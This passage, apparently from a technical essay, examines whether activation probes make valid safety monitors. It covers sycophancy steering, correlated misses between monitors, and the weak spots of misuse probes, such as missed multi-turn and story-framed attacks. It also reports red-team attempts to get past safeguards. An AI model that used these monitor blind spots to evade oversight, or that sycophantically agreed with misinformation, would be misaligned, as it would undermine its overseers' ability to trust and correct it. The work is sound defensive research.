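| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
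| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Praise is clearly distinct from agreement. In Qwen, steering sycophantic agreement did not increase praise much, and steering praise did not make the model much more likely to accept false claims. The directions for praise also had cosine similarities below 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement at every layer.

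The evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate is weaker. Before steering, the model accepted every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. But the results would be the same if the model had a single mechanism for agreement. Strengthening it would make the model accept more false claims, since it already accepted every true one. Weakening it would make the model reject true claims, with little effect on false ones because it already rejected nearly all of them.

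The cosines do not settle this either. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions had a cosine of about 0.99 in early layers and only 0.07 by layer 25. Suppose that the model represents agreement along a direction of length A and the truth of the claim along a perpendicular direction of length T. If the four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, and each behaviour's baseline set contains the other three, the cosine between the two agreement directions is

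(A² − T²)/(A² + T²)

This value is 1 when the model does not yet represent truth, and 0 when it represents truth as strongly as agreement. The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 could therefore mean that the middle layers compute whether the claim is true, without any separate mechanism for sycophancy.

Better evidence comes from a harder set of questions based on TruthfulQA. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, so steering could raise or lower sycophantic agreement. At one layer and steering strength, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and the direction for genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other. A single mechanism for agreement would not easily produce both results. In longer conversations, the direction for sycophantic agreement had 13 times the effect of the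 direction for genuine agreement on how soon the model gave in to the user, but only 1.4 times the effect on how often it changed its position.

Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" as a whole, without separating behaviours such as praise and sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a difference-of-means direction computed from mixed examples will usually overlap with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture. For example, if praise lies along (1, 0) and sycophantic agreement along (0, 1), examples containing equal amounts of both give a direction of (0.5, 0.5), and adding it increases both behaviours.

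## What must be shown before a probe is used as a safety monitor?

A developer who runs two probes usually hopes the second will catch what the first misses. This works only if the probes fail on different cases, so it matters whether "harmfulness" and "refusal" scores measure different things.

### Monitors that miss the same cases

Suppose that each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful requests, and that the system raises an alert if either one fires. A request then gets through only if both miss it. Let p be the share that each monitor misses, and φ the correlation between their misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Then

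joint misses = p² + φp(1 − p)

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests, and φ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, φ is 0 and 1% of harmful requests get past both monitors. If φ is 0.8, the share is 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 8.2%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first monitor misses 100, and the second catches only 18 of these, compared with 90 if the misses were independent.

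A correlation of 0.8 between the *scores* has a smaller effect. If the monitors' scores on harmful requests follow a joint normal distribution with that correlation, both monitors miss about 5.6% of those requests. A correlation over all traffic is a worse guide because it also reflects the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The developer should directly count the harmful requests that both monitors miss.

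A second monitor that uses a different method can catch harmful requests that the first misses, even if both measure the same concept. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared an activation probe with two language models trained as classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get past the safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier. A developer may therefore gain more by adding a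 different type of monitor than by adding another probe labelled with a different concept.

### When the name matters

The name of a score matters most to the person who acts on an alert. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. Claude reports separately whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It uses text rather than activations, but its separate fields let a reviewer prioritize harmful requests that Claude answered over those it refused.

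If a developer named a refusal probe "harmfulness" and later trained the model to refuse less often, the average score would fall, and users would appear to be making less harmful requests. Similarly, a "misuse" probe that tracks toxicity could lead a developer to suspend rude customers and miss polite fraudsters.

A single blended score is good enough if every alert leads to the same action and the developer has tested the score against the outcome of that action. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier. For those exchanges, the system computes

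final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If a monitor blocks every reply whose probe score is too high, the probe can measure a blend of concepts, because the monitor blocks the reply whichever concept raised the score. A blend is not enough when different causes call for different responses, or when someone reports the score as a measurement of a named concept.

### What developers have tested

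Cunningham and colleagues mainly tested whether their whole system stops attacks without blocking ordinary users. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours attacking it. They found one attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none that got answers to all eight. This is good evidence that the system works in its domain, but there is less evidence about what the probe measures. In an earlier comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so it may partly track scientific subject matter.

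Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini's misuse probes for more of the ways a probe can confuse harmful and harmless requests. These probes are meant to detect cyberattacks from the user's input alone. The test data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The table compares a plain linear probe, which averages over all tokens, with the more elaborate probe they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text judge.

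| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

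The linear probe looked usable on short attacks but not on very long prompts, where averaging over all the tokens almost erases the signal from the few harmful ones. The selected probe avoids this by averaging over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest result. It flagged about half as many harmless security questions as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect the topic of security. But it missed far more of the attacks rewritten as stories, so it still depends partly on how the user words the request.

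OpenAI also uses probes, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### From harmful requests to unsafe replies

Developers often want a probe on the request to warn them of an unsafe reply. Li and colleagues' *Latent Safety Probes* is the main test of whether recognising harmful requests is enough for this. It compares probes on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models (7 to 12 billion parameters) with language models trained as safety judges. The judges saw only the request when rating its harmfulness, but also saw the reply when rating the model's behaviour.

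In the first audit, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.98 for harmful requests, compared with 0.90 for a pool of three judges. For unsafe replies, the probes had 0.83 and the judges 0.84. Much of the probes' lead on harmful requests came from Gemma, where the pooled judges reached only 0.77. On the other three models, the probes led by an average of 0.03. When Li and colleagues replaced the judges with a weak baseline, a search for stock refusal phrases, the probes led by 0.385.

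The prompts in the first audit also contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some analyses used the same requests for training and testing. In a second study, Li and colleagues fixed both problems and trained new linear probes to predict unsafe replies directly from the last token of the prompt. A reply counted as unsafe if at least three of four judges labelled it unsafe.

The overall AUROC of such a probe is hard to interpret, because unsafe replies mostly follow harmful requests. Half of the 1,000 requests were harmful, and Llama gave 49 unsafe replies. Suppose that all 49 followed harmful requests. A score that recognised harmful requests perfectly, but contained no other information about the reply, would rank these 49 above the 500 harmless requests and tie them with the 451 harmful requests that got safe replies. Its AUROC for unsafe replies would be

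(500 + 451/2)/951 = 0.76

Among harmful requests, every request would have the same score, so the AUROC would be 0.5. The AUROC within harmful requests is therefore the discriminant evidence, because it shows whether the probe can tell unsafe replies from safe ones when the harmfulness label is fixed. The table gives the same calculation for each model, again assuming that all unsafe replies followed harmful requests.

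| Model | Unsafe replies | Perfect harmfulness score, all requests | New probe, all requests | New probe, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.76 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.76 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.80 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

The probes used something besides the harmfulness label. It might be the model's coming decision, or it might be the topic or wording of the request, if the model answers some kinds of harmful request more often than others. A text-only classifier trained on the same reply labels and tested only on harmful requests would help distinguish these explanations. The figures for harmful requests alone also have no confidence intervals, and three of them depend on about 50 unsafe replies or fewer.

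The improvement from 0.83 to 0.983 does not measure the benefit of training on behaviour. The first figure is an average over four models, while the second is for Llama alone. The probes, labels and prompt formats also changed between the studies. In the second study, the Llama probe reached only 0.808 when the model received raw text instead of a formatted chat, but this change in format also changed the model's replies.

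Two other scenarios from the first audit show how labels can undermine a test. When the researchers gave the model a persona, reply length alone predicted the outcome label with an AUROC of 0.995 in Llama, compared with 0.728 for a score that combined harmfulness and refusal probes. A label this predictable from length may mostly measure length. The probes did better than length only in Mistral, by 0.025.

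In the sycophancy scenario, the judges disagreed about which replies were unsafe. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two general-purpose models agreed with each other at 0.80, but a specialised safety classifier agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. The judges may have applied different criteria, so a probe's accuracy would depend on which judge's labels the researchers used. Small, deliberate changes to the activations could also reverse the rankings of the probes that Li and colleagues attacked.

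### Eleven checks

Li and colleagues set out eleven checks for a probe. The thresholds are their own choices.

| Check | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training examples express the concept and are not placeholders or repeats | Prediction |
| Layer | The layer is in the middle or later part of the model, with results for nearby layers | Prediction |
| Shortcut | Paraphrasing lowers the AUROC by less than 0.15 | Prediction |
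| Transfer | The AUROC is at least 0.75 on kinds of harm left out of training | Prediction |
| Length | Matching examples on length changes the AUROC by at most 0.05 | Prediction |
| Natural text | The AUROC is at least 0.70 on real conversations | Prediction |
| Input only | The probe beats a control that uses only the input embeddings by at least 0.10 | Prediction |
| Shuffled labels | Retraining on shuffled labels gives an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 | Prediction |
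| Altered activations | The researcher reports how far the AUROC falls, with no pass mark | Robustness |
| Agreement of interventions | Three methods have rank correlations of at least 0.6 on how strongly each prompt responds | Causation |
| Specificity | Ablating the direction leaves other abilities nearly unchanged | Causation |

The probes in the first audit passed five of the eight prediction checks and had mixed or incomplete results on the other three, which covered data, length and natural text. The interventions failed the agreement check in all four models. That check may be too strict, because interventions in a separate test changed refusal by 70.8 percentage points in Llama and 45.8 in Gemma. The interventions passed the specificity check in Llama and failed it in Qwen, and the researchers did not test specificity in the other two models.

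A probe could pass all eight prediction checks and still be labelled with the wrong concept. If the model refused every harmful request in the data, a probe labelled "refusal" could actually detect harmfulness and still work on paraphrased requests and new kinds of harm. None of the eleven checks requires a comparison with another concept, so a developer who wants to label two probes as measuring different things needs further tests.

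### A procedure for testing two concepts

The order of these steps matters, because a failure early on can make the later results uninterpretable. The examples use harmfulness and refusal.

1. Define each construct and its labels. The definition should state whether the score describes the request, the reply or something else, and what somebody will do when it is high. Two people or judges should then label the same examples independently. If they agree as poorly as the sycophancy judges did, the probe has no clear target.

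2. Fill all four combinations of the two concepts. The set needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, as well as the two usual combinations. An empty combination is an obvious failure, but a combination with only one kind of prompt is also a problem. If every harmful request that the model answers is presented as fiction, a probe can identify this group by its fictional setting. Each combination should include both plain and fictional requests. With 50 prompts in a combination, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 prompts, the margin is about 7.

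3. Give each concept its own matched controls. For a harmful request, this means a harmless one with the same topic and form. For a refused request, it means an equally harmful one that the model answered. The developer can check the matching by training a classifier on word counts and text length alone. If it separates the examples from the controls about as well as the probe does, the probe may need nothing more than those features.

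4. Rebuild each direction on fresh data, with new requests and a new framing around them. The warning sign is a harmfulness direction that resembles the refusal direction as closely as it resembles its own rebuild. Repeating the training on the same data is a weaker check. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and found that the starting point affected the error, though usually much less than the type of probe did. But this measures only the noise in training, not the effect of the examples.

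5. Add a second method that shares neither the probe's activations nor the source of its labels. For refusal, people can read the replies. When Li and colleagues used one judge both to supply the labels and as the monitor under test, it got a perfect AUROC by construction. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on a classifier's scores, which is a reasonable way to build a monitor, but its agreement with that classifier would be weak evidence of validity. The step fails if the harmfulness probe agrees more closely with the refusal probe than with the second measure of harmfulness, as in the invented correlation matrix, unless unreliability in the second measure explains the gap.

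6. Compare the correlations with their intervals. To get an interval for a correlation r from n independent prompts, the usual method converts r to

   z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

   then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3) and converts the two results back. For r = 0.85 and 200 prompts, the interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.88. If the 200 prompts are really 40 requests with five near-identical wordings each, n is closer to 40 and the interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.92. The prompts should come equally from all four combinations. In the earlier set of 100 prompts, where the labels agreed on 90, even perfect measures of harmfulness and refusal would correlate at 0.8. To compare two correlations, the developer can repeatedly resample the requests and calculate the difference each time. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the data do not show which correlation is higher.

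7. Edit the nuisance attributes one at a time. Klein recommends naming plausible nuisances and testing the score against each of them. The probe fails if changing only the wording, length or format moves its score by a large part of the gap between the classes, and by clearly more than a placebo edit does. Averages can hide shifts in opposite directions, so the developer should also report the average size of the shifts, ignoring their sign. Somebody should read a sample of the edits too. Even after Klein had filtered the edits that added or removed a negation, language models judged that 12% to 22% of them had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or were faulty.

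8. Test cross-effects by steering along each direction and measuring both behaviours, with random directions for comparison. If both directions change both behaviours in the same proportions, they may be one control with two names. If fluency collapses, the test is uninformative. This step is essential for anyone who plans to steer the model or claims that a direction causes a behaviour. It is less important for a monitor that only reads activations.

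9. Test whether the second score improves prediction of the outcome that matters, such as harmful help in the reply. The developer should compare both scores together with the first score alone on new requests, at the same overall false-alarm rate. The second score fails if it does not reduce the misses.

Li and colleagues ran a version of this last test by combining a harmfulness score with a score for whether the prompt was framed as an evaluation. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.05 to −0.23. Adding the evaluation score changed the AUROC for unsafe replies by less than 0.005 in two models and raised it by 0.021 and 0.027 in the other two. A second direction can therefore be nearly perpendicular to the first and still add little useful information.

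The false-alarm rate needs as much attention as the AUROC, because unsafe replies are rare in ordinary traffic. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations contain one, a monitor that catches 90% of them and flags 1% of the rest will raise 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

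### Two names, one name or neither

A developer should keep separate names for two probe scores if each score follows its own label on examples where the labels disagree, and if measures of the same concept agree more closely than measures of different concepts. Nuisance attributes must not explain either result, and the confidence intervals must support both. The case is stronger if the correlation between the concepts, corrected for unreliability, has a confidence interval entirely below 0.8, the range in which Rönkkö and Cho see no evidence of a problem. The developer can still run only one monitor if the second score adds no useful prediction.

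The two names should be merged if both scores follow the same label where the labels disagree, and if each direction resembles the other as closely as it resembles rebuilt versions of itself. The whole interval for the corrected correlation should also be high, for example above 0.9. A small study that finds no difference is not enough. The merged score should be named after the label it follows. If both scores follow refusal, it should be called a refusal score, even if the training examples were labeled "harmful".

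In all other cases, the developer should withhold judgement. These cases include a combination with no examples, judges who disagree about the labels, and an interval as wide as 0.73 to 0.92. The score can still serve as an alarm if it predicts unsafe replies on new traffic at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Until better data are available, the developer should give it a neutral name such as "monitor A" and describe the labels and prompts behind it.
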